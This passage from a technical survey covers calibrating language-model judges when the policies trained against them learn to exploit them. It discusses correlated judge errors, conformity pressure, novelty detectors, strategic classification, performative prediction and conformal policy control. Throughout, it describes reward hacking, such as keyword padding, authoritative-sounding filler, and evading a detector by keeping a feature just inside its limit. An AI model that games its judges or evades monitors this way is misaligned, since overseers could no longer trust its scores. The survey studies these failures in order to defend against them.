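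The optimizer raised a feature like U when it filled a contract-review agent's explanations with keywords the judge rewarded. Wahi calls the change "syntactically legal, semantically vacuous, and metrically triumphant".

### More opinions with the same errors

A developer could try to get a better confidence score by collecting several opinions, whether through Simulated Annotators, repeated samples from the same judge, or a panel of judges. These methods all measure consistency, which is a good guide to accuracy only if the opinions tend to be wrong on different answers. If every opinion gives the same weight to U, they will all agree on the bad answers that sound authoritative.

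Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, separate the two kinds of error. In the simplest version, judge j's error on an answer is c + uⱼ, where c is common to all J judges and uⱼ is particular to one. The parts are independent of each other. Then

variance of the average error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J,

expected disagreement between judges = Var(u) · (J − 1)/J,

where disagreement is the variance of the judges' scores for one answer. Averaging reduces only the particular errors, and disagreement measures only those. The common error c doesn't appear in the second formula, so a panel can agree closely and still be badly wrong.

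We can't estimate the judges' common error just by collecting more of their scores. If the true quality of some answers were higher and every judge's error on them were lower by the same amount, the scores would be the same. Afrin and Shihab conclude that we also need outside evidence of quality, such as human labels, or further assumptions.

Afrin and Shihab also bound how much a panel can overstate the quality of the answer it scores highest out of K. If the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the average overstatement is at most √(2v · ln K), where v is the variance of the panel's average error. Any error that is the same for every answer to the prompt is added to this. If Var(c) and Var(u) are both 0.5 and K is 16, the bound is 2.35 for one judge, 1.86 for four judges and 1.67 for infinitely many. The bound still applies if the search reacts to earlier scores, but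 only if the same limit on the tails holds given everything the search has found so far. They note that this condition can fail when a policy and its evaluators develop together in training.

Panels did help in their experiments, which used five judges to choose among 32 answers to school mathematics problems. The average of all five picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than a single judge (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8), and it overstated quality less. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores clearly beat the plain average. The model writing the answers was weak, and only 3% of them were correct, so the size of the gain may differ with stronger models. They also tried to certify a limit on the overstatement from 80 pairs of answers. The result was valid but uninformative, and they estimate that a useful one would take about 100,000 pairs.

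Correlated errors reduce the effective size of a panel of judges, just as they do for clustered labels. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine language models, which makes them equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one if their errors had been independent. Simulated annotators come from a single model, so we expect their errors to be even more correlated. At a correlation of 0.8, five simulated annotators would be equivalent to only 1.2 independent ones.

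Training can find and amplify these shared errors. In an early demonstration, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained policies against the average score of five reward models pretrained from different random seeds. They found several hacks that all five models scored highly. Lists appeared in about 8% of answers in the preference data but in roughly 50% of the trained chat assistant's answers, although they were no more common in preferred answers than in rejected ones. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length. When the reward was factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which gave them fewer chances to be wrong.

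Eisenstein and colleagues attribute this to how ensembles behave away from their training data. Members tend to disagree near the boundary between good and bad answers, so their disagreement identifies close calls. But a policy can move its outputs far from that boundary, to a region where all members extrapolate in the same wrong direction. The reward models in the experiment had at most 3 billion parameters. They never abstained, so the experiment shows the shared error but not how it would affect an abstention rate.

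Newer judges from different developers also make the same mistakes. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, used language models as judges to train two models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". The judges gave low scores to correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as Rome for the Roman Empire. Yue and Vance also compared four judges from four laboratories on one dataset. When one judge rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time. Some of that overlap probably arose because the judges were strict: Yue and Vance had raised their thresholds to teach the models to abstain.

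A majority vote didn't help. With five judges, it rejected ten or eleven of the twelve correct answers of this kind in the training data. The two trained models then refused to name 85% and 95% of the former capitals they had known. These errors were false rejections, but a panel's agreement hides false approvals in the same way.

### Agreement under pressure

A judge's confidence can also change because of what other models appear to believe. Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, studied this in models answering multiple-choice questions, not in judges. They calibrated prediction sets on four open models answering alone, so that the sets contained the correct option 90% of the time. When they added an invented conversation in which several other models all gave the same wrong answer, that share fell to 74%.

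Hu and Su also tested a rule for sending cases to people. The system averages the four models' probabilities, answers if the prediction set contains a single option, and otherwise escalates the question to a person. When the invented conversation changed the system's top answer from right to wrong, the prediction set contained only the wrong answer in 12.1% of cases, so the system gave that answer without escalating. The figure was 71.4% for Qwen2.5-32B, which was the largest model they tested and the most confident when answering alone.

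The combined system did give a warning under pressure, because its escalations rose sharply. It answered 44.6% of all questions on its own without pressure and only 9.2% under pressure. Averaging the four models protected it from most of the confident errors, even though all four had read the same conversation. The result for Qwen2.5-32B is much closer to what we fear from a judge that a policy has learned to fool.

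An attacker can also do damage that barely shows in the average. When Hu and Su applied pressure only to the 10% of questions on which the system was least confident, coverage on those questions fell from 92% to 52%, but overall coverage fell only from 90% to 86%.

Reweighting the questions can't restore coverage, because the questions haven't changed. Weights based on the conversation wouldn't help either, because the attacker chooses the conversation and can change it after the developer has estimated the weights. Recalibrating on cases with pressure brought coverage back to 90%, but the system then answered only 3.6% of questions on its own and escalated the rest.

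A policy trained against a judge could apply similar pressure without access to other models by writing in its answer that several experts had checked the result. Hu and Su didn't test this, but their findings suggest that a developer could do so by adding such claims to wrong answers and counting how often the judge changes its verdict. In their experiments, the models that changed their answers most often under pressure also tended to lose the most coverage. A model's confidence when answering alone was a poor predictor of that loss.

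### When disagreement is informative

Disagreement between judges can reveal errors they don't share. In the model with V and U, suppose a second judge uses only V. At t = 4, it would reject 56% of the bad answers that the first judge confidently approves. A second judge with the same formula as the first would reject none of them.

Real reward models fall somewhere in between. Eisenstein and colleagues found that their reward models agreed less on how to rank a policy's summaries as training went on. Agreement fell further when the penalty for moving away from the starting policy was weak, and pairs of models with different pretraining agreed less than pairs with the same pretraining. But the study also found hacks that every reward model in the ensemble scored highly. Growing disagreement therefore gives a developer good reason to suspect a problem, but the developer can't conclude that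 the answers the models still agree on are good.

In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) used disagreement between judges during training. Two judges rated each answer against a rubric, and the training algorithm ignored any answer where their ratings differed by more than 30% of the scale. With one pair of judges, this raised the trained model's score on the HealthBench medical benchmark from 0.307 to 0.347, and with another pair from 0.330 to 0.364. The best model trained with a single judge scored 0.339. GPT-4o-mini graded the benchmark and was also one of the training judges, but the method still came first when a model from another family regraded the answers.

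The size of the benefit is uncertain. On a subset of 1,000 prompts, the score was 0.314 without a filter, 0.273 with the 2% of answers with the most disagreement filtered out, 0.330 with 5% filtered out, and 0.251 with 14% filtered out. There is no obvious reason why filtering out 2% should hurt and 5% should help, so part of the difference may come from chance variation between training runs. The confidence intervals for HealthBench don't capture that variation because they come from resampling the test results. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Liu and colleagues trained each version five times, and the improvement over the best single judge, from 0.406 to 0.412, was not statistically significant.

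Filtering also means that the policy learns only from answers on which the judges roughly agree, including those that fool both. Liu and colleagues point out that when one judge correctly spots a safety problem that the other misses, the filter discards that warning. A judge that abstains could make better use of the same disagreement by sending the case to a person.

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Pessimism's Paradox* that a policy can also exploit answers that fool some members of an ensemble but not others. They trained three versions of a 14-billion-parameter policy, each with a different penalty for moving away from a reference model, then trained each further against an ensemble of three small reward models. From the weakest penalty to the strongest, average disagreement in the ensemble rose from 1.80 to 2.09, even though the answers were closer to the reward models'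 training data. Their distance from that data, measured on the reward model's internal representations, fell from 0.175 to 0.163.

This evidence is weak. With only three settings, two quantities would line up in perfect order by chance one time in six. Sahoo and colleagues measured the distance before the final stage of training and the disagreement during it, so the two numbers don't describe the same answers. Their main measure of reward hacking is also hard to interpret. It subtracts true performance from the ensemble's score, after rescaling both, and it was negative for most of training. They read this as the ensemble overestimating performance, but by their definition a negative value should mean that the ensemble underestimated it.

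Disagreement between judges is most useful when they were trained on different data and the policy has not been rewarded for making them agree. A common way to discourage hacking is to subtract a penalty for disagreement from the average score. This can remove errors that only one judge overrates, but it also pushes the policy towards answers that all the judges score highly, so disagreement gradually stops being a useful signal.

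### Novelty as a second reason to abstain

Since confidence doesn't measure familiarity, a developer can measure familiarity separately and have the judge abstain when an output is unusual as well as when its confidence is low. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, built a detector for unusual outputs into a reward model. Their model compresses each response into an internal representation that keeps the information relevant to human preferences and discards much of the rest. They then compute the response's Mahalanobis distance from the policy's responses before reinforcement learning, which accounts for how much those earlier responses vary in each direction.

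If the representations of ordinary responses follow a normal distribution, the squared distance follows a chi-squared distribution, which gives a p-value for each response. The detector flags responses whose p-value is below a cutoff such as 0.01. Across four language models and 15 datasets, the responses that GPT-4 identified as hacked consistently appeared as outliers. The reward depends on the same representation, so a hack has to change the representation to raise the score, but the changed representation can still be within the normal range. A cutoff of 0.01 limits the share of ordinary responses that the detector flags to about 1%, but doesn't limit the share of hacked responses it misses.

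A detector that flags unfamiliar answers can also remove more correct verdicts than wrong ones. In the model with V and U, suppose a detector flags any answer with U outside −4.3 to 4.3, the range that contains 99% of the calibration answers. At t = 4, the judge without the detector gives 725 verdicts per 1,000 answers, and 230 of them are wrong. If it also abstains on flagged answers, it gives 302 verdicts, and 151 of them are wrong. The number of errors falls, but the disagreement rate rises from 32% to 50%. Good answers sounded more authoritative before the push, so it takes 69% of them past the limit but only 18% of the bad ones.

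The same detector works much better as an alarm for the whole policy. It flags 1% of answers before training, 9% at t = 2 and 43% at t = 4. A few hundred unlabelled answers would be enough to detect the rise at t = 2, when the judge's average confidence has hardly changed. Miao and colleagues similarly use the share of flagged responses to decide when to stop training and which settings to use. A high share doesn't show whether the policy has become better or has learned to fool the judge, so people still need to label some of the new answers.

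Miao and colleagues also use the distance as a penalty in training, and they report that GPT-4 rated the resulting responses as better. Such a penalty can limit how far a policy exploits any one feature, but it also trains the policy to avoid detection. In the model, the policy could set U to 4.2 in every answer, just inside the detector's limit. The detector would then flag nothing and the judge would abstain on only 13% of cases, yet people would disagree with 44% of its verdicts. A check on the whole batch would show that U no longer varies, but a policy trained against that check could learn to vary it.

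Experiments with other detectors and penalties point to the same difficulty. In *Better Call Reward*, the reward for legal answers depended on surface features, and the policy learned to sound competent without committing itself. The policy also gamed a diagnostic score built to catch this behaviour. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes how correcting a reward model's bias towards one feature, such as length, can shift optimization to another. In its experiment, accuracy fell under a length penalty, possibly because the policy switched to more confident wording, which reward models tend to favour. The paper did not test this explanation directly and used only one dataset, one reward model and one policy.

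## Strategic classification and performative prediction as theories of judged outputs

A policy that learns to avoid a detector or satisfy a checklist is responding to a rule. Strategic classification and performative prediction are two theories of such responses that predate AI judges. They were developed with loan applicants, students and spammers in mind, and they try to predict the response so that the rule-maker can allow for it in advance.

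### A published rule and a cost of gaming

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) begins with an example from school admissions. The number of books in a family's home is highly correlated with a child's success at school, so a school might want to use it to select students. But books are cheap, and parents who know the rule can buy many that nobody reads.

Hardt and colleagues model strategic classification as a game between a Jury and a Contestant. The Jury publishes a classifier, and the Contestant may then change the input at a cost that both players know. Acceptance counts as +1 and rejection as −1, so the Contestant makes a change only if it leads to acceptance and costs less than 2. The Jury wants its decisions to be right about the original inputs.

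Suppose subjects have scores from 0 to 10, the Jury wants to accept those with 5 or more, each extra point takes one unit of effort, and acceptance is worth two units. If the published threshold is 5, everyone above 3 moves up to 5 or is already there, and is accepted. If the threshold is 7, everyone above 5 moves up to 7 or is already there, and nobody below 5 finds it worthwhile to move. The Jury is then right about everyone except those at exactly 5, who would gain nothing by moving. However, a deserving subject at 5.5 has to spend 1.5 units of effort to be accepted. The Jury also has to know how much effort a point takes. If some subjects need only half a unit per point, they can climb 4 points, and those above 3 can reach the threshold of 7.

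Some changes are real improvements. Let g be the share of each gained point that is real, so that g is 0 for unread books and 1 for genuine study. The weakest subjects who still bother to move start 2 points below the threshold θ, and their true score ends at θ − 2 + 2g. Setting this equal to 5 gives

θ = 7 − 2g.

The right threshold is 7 under pure gaming and 5 under pure improvement. Keeping it at 7 under pure improvement would reject subjects who start between 3 and 5 and would have improved enough to deserve acceptance.

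In the earlier two-feature model of a judge, raising U (how authoritative an answer sounds) is gaming, and raising V (how sound its reasoning is) is improvement. Both changes raise the judge's score by the same amount, so estimating g requires human labels. Hardt and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring accuracy on the original input, which treats every change as gaming. This makes sense for spammers but not for training, where the purpose is to improve the outputs.

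The best rule is also hard to compute in general. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient, nearly optimal algorithm for costs of the form max(0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)), where x is the original input and y the new one. The books example has this form because the cost is the price of the extra books. For arbitrary costs, they prove that finding even a good approximation is NP-hard. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that no polynomial-time algorithm can find even a local optimum unless the complexity classes P and PLS are equal, which most researchers believe they are not.

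Hardt and colleagues tested their method on reviews from a Brazilian social network, where spammers try to pass as ordinary users. It beat a standard classifier even with a small amount of gaming and a cost function that was only roughly right.

### Rules that change their own data

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) drops the cost function and describes only the result of the response. Its central object, the distribution map D(θ), gives the distribution of inputs and labels once a rule with parameters θ is in use. Strategic classification is the special case in which each subject picks the best response. The map also covers predictions that change the outcome itself, as when a bank charges risky borrowers more interest and so makes them more likely to default.

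A rule can now be good in two ways. It is performatively stable if no other rule has a lower loss on the data it produces, so refitting on that data would return the same rule. It is performatively optimal if no other rule has a lower loss when each rule is evaluated on the data it produces.

An example adapted from Perdomo and colleagues shows the difference between a stable model and an optimal one. A feature X is +1 or −1, a model forecasts an event with probability 0.5 + θX, and the event occurs with probability 0.5 + 0.2X + 0.2θX. A stable θ must equal 0.2 + 0.2θ, so it is 0.25. When X is +1, the stable model forecasts 75%, and the event happens 75% of the time. The optimal model, with θ = 1/3, forecasts 83% in the same case, and the event happens 77% of the time. Its squared error is still slightly lower (0.183 compared with 0.188) because more extreme forecasts make the outcome easier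 to predict. Only the stable model is calibrated, so it is the better choice for someone who wants trustworthy confidence scores.

Refitting leads to a stable rule if the data don't react too strongly. The map is ε-sensitive if changing the parameters by a distance d moves the data by at most εd in Wasserstein distance. Perdomo and colleagues also assume that the loss curves upward at a rate of at least γ and that its gradient changes at a rate of at most β as the parameters or the data change. Each refit then multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. If

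ε < γ/β,

refitting converges to a single stable point from any start. They prove that convergence can fail if any one of these conditions is dropped. In their simulation of loan applicants who adjust their credit features, refitting settled within a few rounds when the sensitivity was low and never settled when it was high.

Suppose a developer refits a judge's threshold on a ten-point scale after each round of training. The policy's scores rise in proportion to the threshold it last had to pass, so the new threshold is 4 + ε times the previous one. With ε = 0.5 and a start at 4, the thresholds are 4, 6, 7, 7.5 and so on, and the distance to the stable value of 8 halves each time. With ε = 1.2, they are 4, 8.8 and 14.56, so after two updates the threshold is off the scale and the judge approves nothing. There is still a fixed point at −20, but each refit increases the distance to it by 20%.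 (For a threshold fitted by squared error, γ equals β, so the condition is simply ε < 1.)

A sudden response can also prevent convergence. In another example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 0 whenever the forecast is at least 1/2 and 1 whenever it is lower, so refitting alternates forever between forecasts of 1 and 0. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) avoids this problem by using no-regret algorithms, whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. Picking at random from the models such an algorithm has produced gives an approximately stable mixture for any distribution map.

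This is a strong theorem about stability, but a stable judge can be useless. In the alternating example, small gradient steps would keep the forecast close to 1/2, and the outcome would be 1 about half the time. Such a judge would be about 50% confident in everything and never give a verdict. The method can also be expensive, because each deployment of a judge could mean another training run of the policy. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) notes that the number of deployments grows polynomially in the inverse of the tolerated error.

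### Calibrating against listed responses

Three papers extend statistical guarantees to populations that respond to the model. *Strategic Conformal Prediction* (Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert, 2025) assumes that the developer can list the ways subjects might alter their inputs. The method computes each calibration case's conformal score under every listed alteration, keeps the worst one, and sets the cutoff from these worst scores. If the original cases are exchangeable, so are their worst scores, and the usual proof then shows that, with probability at least 1 − α, the prediction set contains the true label under all the listed alterations at once.

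The theorem allows the alterations to exploit the scoring function, provided they do not change the true label or depend on the calibrated cutoff.

The main experiments used student dropout, spam and online shopping tasks, with simulated subjects who tried to get an unwanted label out of the prediction set. At a 90% target, the sets from ordinary conformal prediction contained the true label under every alteration in 15% to 76% of cases, compared with 87% to 92% for the new method. But the new method needed larger sets, which for spam, with a standard model and one type of alteration, gained 1.06 labels on average. Spam has only two labels, so many of the larger sets must have contained both, and a judge with such a set would have to abstain.

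The model with V and U shows the same trade-off. Suppose the developer expects training to add at most 4 to U and wants people to disagree with no more than 10% of approvals even if it adds the full 4. The judge's log-odds threshold must then rise from 2.2 to about 4.8. If training does not raise U at all, the judge approves only 8% of good answers, compared with 46% at the old threshold. If training adds 6, people disagree with 27% of approvals even at the higher threshold. Csillag and colleagues likewise found that their method gave no general protection when subjects put in more effort than the calibration had allowed for.

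### Loosening a threshold step by step

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, let the population respond to the threshold itself. They start with a threshold so strict that the loss is zero, collect labelled cases while it is in use, and then loosen it as far as this condition allows:

observed loss + sampling margin + τ · (size of the step) ≤ α.

The last term allows for the response to the change in threshold. If the first two terms add up to 0.03 at the new threshold, α is 0.05 and τ is 1.38, the threshold can move by at most 0.014. The procedure then collects new labels under the new threshold and repeats the calculation until the steps are very small.

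Li and colleagues mainly assume that the distribution of losses moves by at most γ times the change in the threshold, and that τ is at least γ. They also require the loss to be continuous and never rise as the threshold gets stricter. They then prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected loss stays at or below α at every threshold used along the way, and the final threshold is not much stricter than necessary.

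In their test on credit data, a model either accepted an application automatically or sent it to a person, much like a judge that abstains. Simulated applicants lowered their predicted risk by 0.3 whenever that was enough for automatic acceptance. With 2,000 labels per round and a τ above the measured sensitivity (at most 1.38), the procedure kept the loss below its limit of 0.3. Some smaller values of τ also kept the loss below the limit, so the reserve was probably larger than necessary.

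That loss is the share of all applicants whom the model accepts and who then fail to repay. About half the applicants in the data failed to repay, so a limit of 0.3 would allow the model to accept roughly 60% of them. The theorem doesn't cover the disagreement rate among accepted cases, which can rise with a stricter threshold. Li and colleagues acknowledge that γ is usually unknown and suggest using knowledge of the problem to choose a high enough τ.

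### Coverage at equilibrium

In *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026) require coverage on the data that a stable predictor produces. If two predictors are a distance d apart, the distributions of data they produce may differ by at most L·d in total variation distance.

Suppose refitting has brought the current predictor within ε of the stable one, and the developer calibrates on fresh data produced by the current predictor. Coverage at the stable point is then at least 1 − α − Lε. With L = 0.5 and ε = 0.04, a 90% guarantee falls to 88%.

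Feedback also magnifies errors. In the threshold example, an error of 0.1 in the constant 4 moves the stable threshold by 0.2 when the sensitivity L is 0.5, and by 1 when L is 0.9. In general, feedback multiplies the error by 1/(1 − L). Sampling error shrinks only with the square root of the number of labels, so for the same accuracy as without feedback, the developer needs about 1/(1 − L)² times as many labels, or 4 times as many at L = 0.5 and 100 times as many at L = 0.9.

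For L ≥ 1, Mahrous and Di Pietro prove that no procedure with a fixed number of samples can guarantee both coverage and informative prediction sets in every environment. Their proof uses two environments, one where the outcome is slightly more likely than the model forecasts and one where it is slightly less likely. Samples from the two look almost the same, but refitting leads to an outcome that almost always happens in one environment and almost never in the other. This is a worst-case result, so some environments with strong feedback may still be easy to certify.

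In a simulation based on credit data, intervals calibrated on data from before the response covered well below 90% as manipulation grew, while refitting and fresh calibration kept coverage close to 90% with wider intervals. In a simpler simulation with L up to 0.7, the required number of samples grew roughly as predicted.

Mahrous and Di Pietro apply the total variation condition to strategic classification whenever subjects' responses change smoothly with the classifier, but the condition also seems to require smoothly spread inputs. In the first threshold example, everyone who games the rule stops exactly at the threshold. If 30% of subjects game the rule, moving the threshold from 7 to 7.01 shifts all of them, and the total variation distance is about 0.30. L would then have to be at least 30, and an even smaller change would require a larger L.

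### What the policy pays for a trick

Applying these theories to a trained policy requires something to play the part of the gaming cost. A policy does not pay for books, but developers often subtract b times the KL divergence from the starting policy from the reward. Suppose the policy's usual answers to a prompt earn nothing and a trick earns 1. If the starting policy writes the trick with probability p, switching to it entirely costs b · ln(1/p), so the switch pays if

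b · ln(1/p) < 1.

In the sample that Lyu and colleagues drew, about 1 answer in 9,200 was an empty trick, which corresponds to 9.1 nats. With b = 0.05, the penalty is 0.46, and the policy still gains a lot by switching to the trick. Raising b above about 0.11 would remove that gain. But a correct solution that the policy finds once in 9,200 attempts incurs the same penalty, so the penalty discourages improvement as much as gaming. In practice, training may stop long before it reaches the optimal policy, so the result also depends on how often the policy samples a trick.

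### How strongly a policy reacts

The sensitivity of a policy trained by reinforcement learning is generally unknown, and measuring it would require training policies against slightly different judges and comparing the results. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) defines the distribution map on a model's predictions instead of its parameters. This suits a judge, because only the judge's scores affect the policy. The sensitivity then depends on how we measure the distance between two judges.

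Two judges might differ only in whether they accept the response "Thought Process:". If the starting policy writes it once in 10,000 answers, the judges differ by only 0.0001 on average on that policy's answers. The policy that Zhao and colleagues trained gave this response to 94% of questions. If a policy trained against the judge that rejects it never gave it, the total variation distance between the two trained policies would be at least 0.94, so L would be at least 0.94/0.0001 = 9,400.

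We could instead measure the largest difference between the judges on any text. For yes-or-no judges this is 1 whenever they differ at all, so L can't exceed 1. But here L is at least 0.94, which multiplies the number of labels by almost 280. The developer would also have to know that the current judge is close to the stable one on every possible text, which they couldn't establish from any sample.

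The theory of Perdomo and colleagues also requires that the same rule always produces the same distribution. A policy changes with every training step, even when the judge is fixed. We could define D as the result of a complete training run of fixed length, but runs with the same judge can end differently. On hard problems, Lyu and colleagues found that policies exploited one judge in only one run out of three. An average over runs would not describe the policy a developer deploys.

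### Responding to the score or to the threshold

Whether the policy reacts to the threshold depends on how the developer computes the reward. If the reward is the judge's raw score, the threshold plays no part in training. Unlike the Contestant, which stops just above the threshold, the policy continues to gain from higher scores. This case satisfies Csillag and colleagues' assumption that responses depend on the score but not on the threshold. Changing the threshold after training doesn't change the outputs, so the feedback that Li and colleagues guard against is absent.

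If the reward is 1 above the certified threshold and 0 below it, changing the threshold changes the incentive, so their step-by-step procedure is relevant. A small step could still make a new trick worthwhile and change the outputs a lot, which would violate the assumption that γ is limited.

Hardt and colleagues warn that keeping a classifier secret is not a robust defence, because outsiders can learn about it from its decisions. A policy trained against a judge sees the results of many such decisions, so it can learn which texts get high scores even if the developer keeps the threshold out of the reward.

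### Guarantees that need no model of the response

The first of the two steps in Mahrous and Di Pietro's result needs no limit on L. Once the predictor is fixed, calibration on fresh data it produces is valid for further data it produces in the same way. A developer can do the same by freezing the policy and the judge after training and having people label new outputs, as with best-of-N winners. The usual threshold scan then applies to that policy, however strongly the judge influenced it.

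Any further training requires new labels, so ten rounds with 500 labels each would take 5,000. To keep the chance of one or more bad certificates to at most 10%, the developer could divide δ by ten, as when choosing among ten prompts for the judge, but the running example would then fail again.

A list of known tricks is useful for testing the judge even if it is incomplete. But Csillag and colleagues' guarantee covers only the listed changes to answers like the old ones, and a trained policy can write new kinds of answers, using tricks nobody has listed.

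When feedback is too strong, Mahrous and Di Pietro recommend weakening it instead of collecting more data. For a judge, this could mean limiting how much more likely training can make any answer, or certifying the policy with a judge whose scores were not used to train that policy.

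## Restricting the policy so that the calibration still holds

A developer can limit how far a new policy moves instead of working out how badly it breaks a certificate. The most useful limit is a cap on the likelihood ratio. If no answer becomes more than twice as likely as it was under the policy that produced the calibration set, no kind of error can become more than twice as common. This holds even for errors that the calibration set misses. Best-of-N sampling never makes an answer more than N times as likely, but ordinary training has no built-in cap.

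Choosing the cap is harder. A strict cap throws away most of the gains from training. If the developer picks the loosest cap that looks safe on the labelled data, they are using the same data to choose the policy and to test it.

### Labels that shape the next policy

Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, call this kind of dependence feedback covariate shift. In their example, an engineer measures some proteins, fits a model to the measurements and uses it to propose a new protein. The labelled cases are independent draws from one distribution, but together they determine the distribution that the test case is drawn from. The relation between inputs and labels is the same in both distributions.

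Weighted conformal prediction weights each case by how likely it is to have been the test case. Under ordinary covariate shift, the new distribution doesn't depend on the labelled data, so the weight of a labelled case is its likelihood ratio. Under feedback, different labelled data would have led to a different distribution. If labelled case i had been the test case, the actual test case would have been among the labelled data, and the developer would have ended up with a different policy. The weight of case i is therefore its probability under that other policy, divided by its probability under the old one.

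Suppose the old policy writes lists and prose equally often, and people have approved five lists and three prose answers. The developer sets the new policy's share of lists to (approved lists + 1) / (approved answers + 2), which is 60%. Ordinary reweighting gives a labelled prose answer a weight of 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. But suppose the test case is a list that people would approve. If it had replaced one of the approved prose answers, the share of lists would have been 70%, so the correct weight for that prose answer is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. If people would reject that list, the correct weight is 0.67. The label is unknown, so the method repeats the calculation for every possible label.

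Fannjiang and colleagues prove that prediction sets with these weights contain the true label with probability at least 1 − α, however the data determine the new distribution. The guarantee requires that the order of the data not matter and that the new distribution contain nothing the old one could never produce. In general, the method requires a separate training run for each combination of a case and a possible label. With 500 labeled cases and a yes-or-no question, that is about 1,000 runs, too many to be practical for a language model.

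A developer can avoid this by using some of the labels for training and the rest for calibration, so that the shift is again ordinary covariate shift. Splitting the labels doesn't help if the developer also uses the calibration labels to decide how far the policy may move.

### Choosing the cap with the calibration data

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, solve this problem by making the choice of the cap part of the calibration. They start with a safe policy whose average loss is at most α, labelled outputs from that policy, and an optimized policy trained in any way. They then mix the two policies, giving answer y a probability proportional to

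min(π_new(y), β · π_old(y)).

A very small β gives back the safe policy, and a very large one gives the optimized policy.

The method works with any bounded loss, so it can also guarantee a level of agreement with people. A developer could set the loss to 1 for an accepted verdict that people disagree with, 0 for one they agree with, and α for an abstention. The average loss is then at most α exactly when people disagree with at most a fraction α of the accepted verdicts.

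To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the judge accepts everything, so that the 200 accepted cases of the running example are the whole calibration set, with 8 disagreements on the 20 padded answers and 4 on the 180 ordinary ones. The optimized policy again writes padded answers half the time, so the likelihood ratios are 5 and 0.56. The procedure then has four steps:

1. It starts with β = 0.56, which reproduces the old policy.
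2. For each larger β, it reweights the 200 labelled answers to match the mixed policy.
3. It adds an imaginary answer with the largest possible weight and the worst possible loss, to stand in for the unlabelled test case.
4. It stops before the weighted average loss exceeds α.

For α = 0.10, it stops at β = 1.13. The resulting policy produces padded answers 18% of the time, and people disagree with about 9% of the verdicts. To sample from this policy, the developer generates drafts with the optimized policy, keeps every ordinary one, and keeps each padded one with probability 1.13/5, or about 23%. This keeps 61% of the drafts, so the largest likelihood ratio is 1.13/0.61, or about 1.8, not 1.13.

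The search has to start at the safe end. If it tried every β and kept the most aggressive one that looked safe, it would favour values whose risk the data happened to underestimate. Even so, the guarantee has a small correction. For a loss between 0 and 1, the expected loss is at most

α + max(α, 1 − α) · ε,

where ε measures the average relative change in the cap when one calibration case replaces another. If the cap moves by 2% on average, a limit of 10% becomes 11.8%.

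### The price of the cap

In the example, the mixed policy moves only about a fifth of the way from the old policy to the optimized one. Like a KL penalty, the cap also limits rare good answers as much as answers that trick the judge.

Prinster and colleagues tested the method on a small language model that proposed 32-token sequences in a simulated biomolecular design task. Without control, the share of invalid sequences soon rose above 80%. Their method limited this share while the sequences still improved. With limits above 60%, the controlled policies did slightly better than the uncontrolled one, probably because they wasted fewer evaluations on invalid sequences. However, a 60% limit still allows most sequences to be invalid, and a developer who wants a 10% limit would have to restrict the policy far more.

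In another experiment, a model chose which data points to label next in three regression datasets. The method kept violations of an artificial constraint at the 20% target while prediction error fell, sometimes below the error without control.

The method would need much more computation for long answers. In the earlier example, 300-token answers had a typical likelihood ratio of 3.3 million. With a cap of 1.13, the sampler would keep a typical draft about once in three million attempts. The developer can draw drafts from the old policy instead, which is efficient when the cap is very small, but the mixed policy is then close to the old one.

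### Dependence between rounds

*High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (Guo, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) raises two objections to conformal policy control. The method's guarantee requires exact weights, which require too much computation after a few rounds. The guarantee also limits only the expected risk, so a particular calibration set may still lead to an unsafe policy.

The weights take a lot of computation because each round's policy depends on the data from earlier rounds. Suppose the first policy gives answers A and B a probability of 0.5 each, and the second gives A 0.2 and B 0.8. If we know that the two rounds produced A and B but not in which order, the order A then B has relative probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, and B then A has 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. The probability that B was the latest answer is 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.10) = 0.8, which is its weight. With 20 answers,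 the calculation has to sum over more than two quintillion orders.

Prinster and colleagues avoid this by treating all past policies as a single mixture, but they don't prove how close the result is to the exact weights. Guo and colleagues instead use the Sinkhorn algorithm. They make a table with a row for each policy and a column for each answer, and rescale it until every row and column adds up to 1. The last row then gives approximate weights. In the example with A and B, B gets a weight of 0.67 instead of the exact 0.8. The approximation is much better when there are many answers and none dominates, and Guo and colleagues found only small errors in their tests. But it can understate the weight of an answer that the new policy strongly favours, and such answers matter most under optimization.

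To control the risk with high probability, they add a margin for the largest underestimate among all the candidate policies. They estimate this margin by multiplying each case's contribution to the error by a random number, adding up the results, and repeating this many times. In the running example of 12 disagreements in 200, a single candidate with equal weights has an estimated risk of 6.5%, including the imaginary worst case. Adding a margin of 2.2 points at δ = 0.10 gives 8.7%, close to the exact binomial bound of 8.8%. More candidates require a larger margin.

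This guarantee holds only in the limit of many rounds. The proof also assumes that the set of candidate policies is fixed and finite, that each candidate gives every possible action at least some minimum probability, and that past policies stabilize over time. For long texts, this minimum would have to be extremely small.

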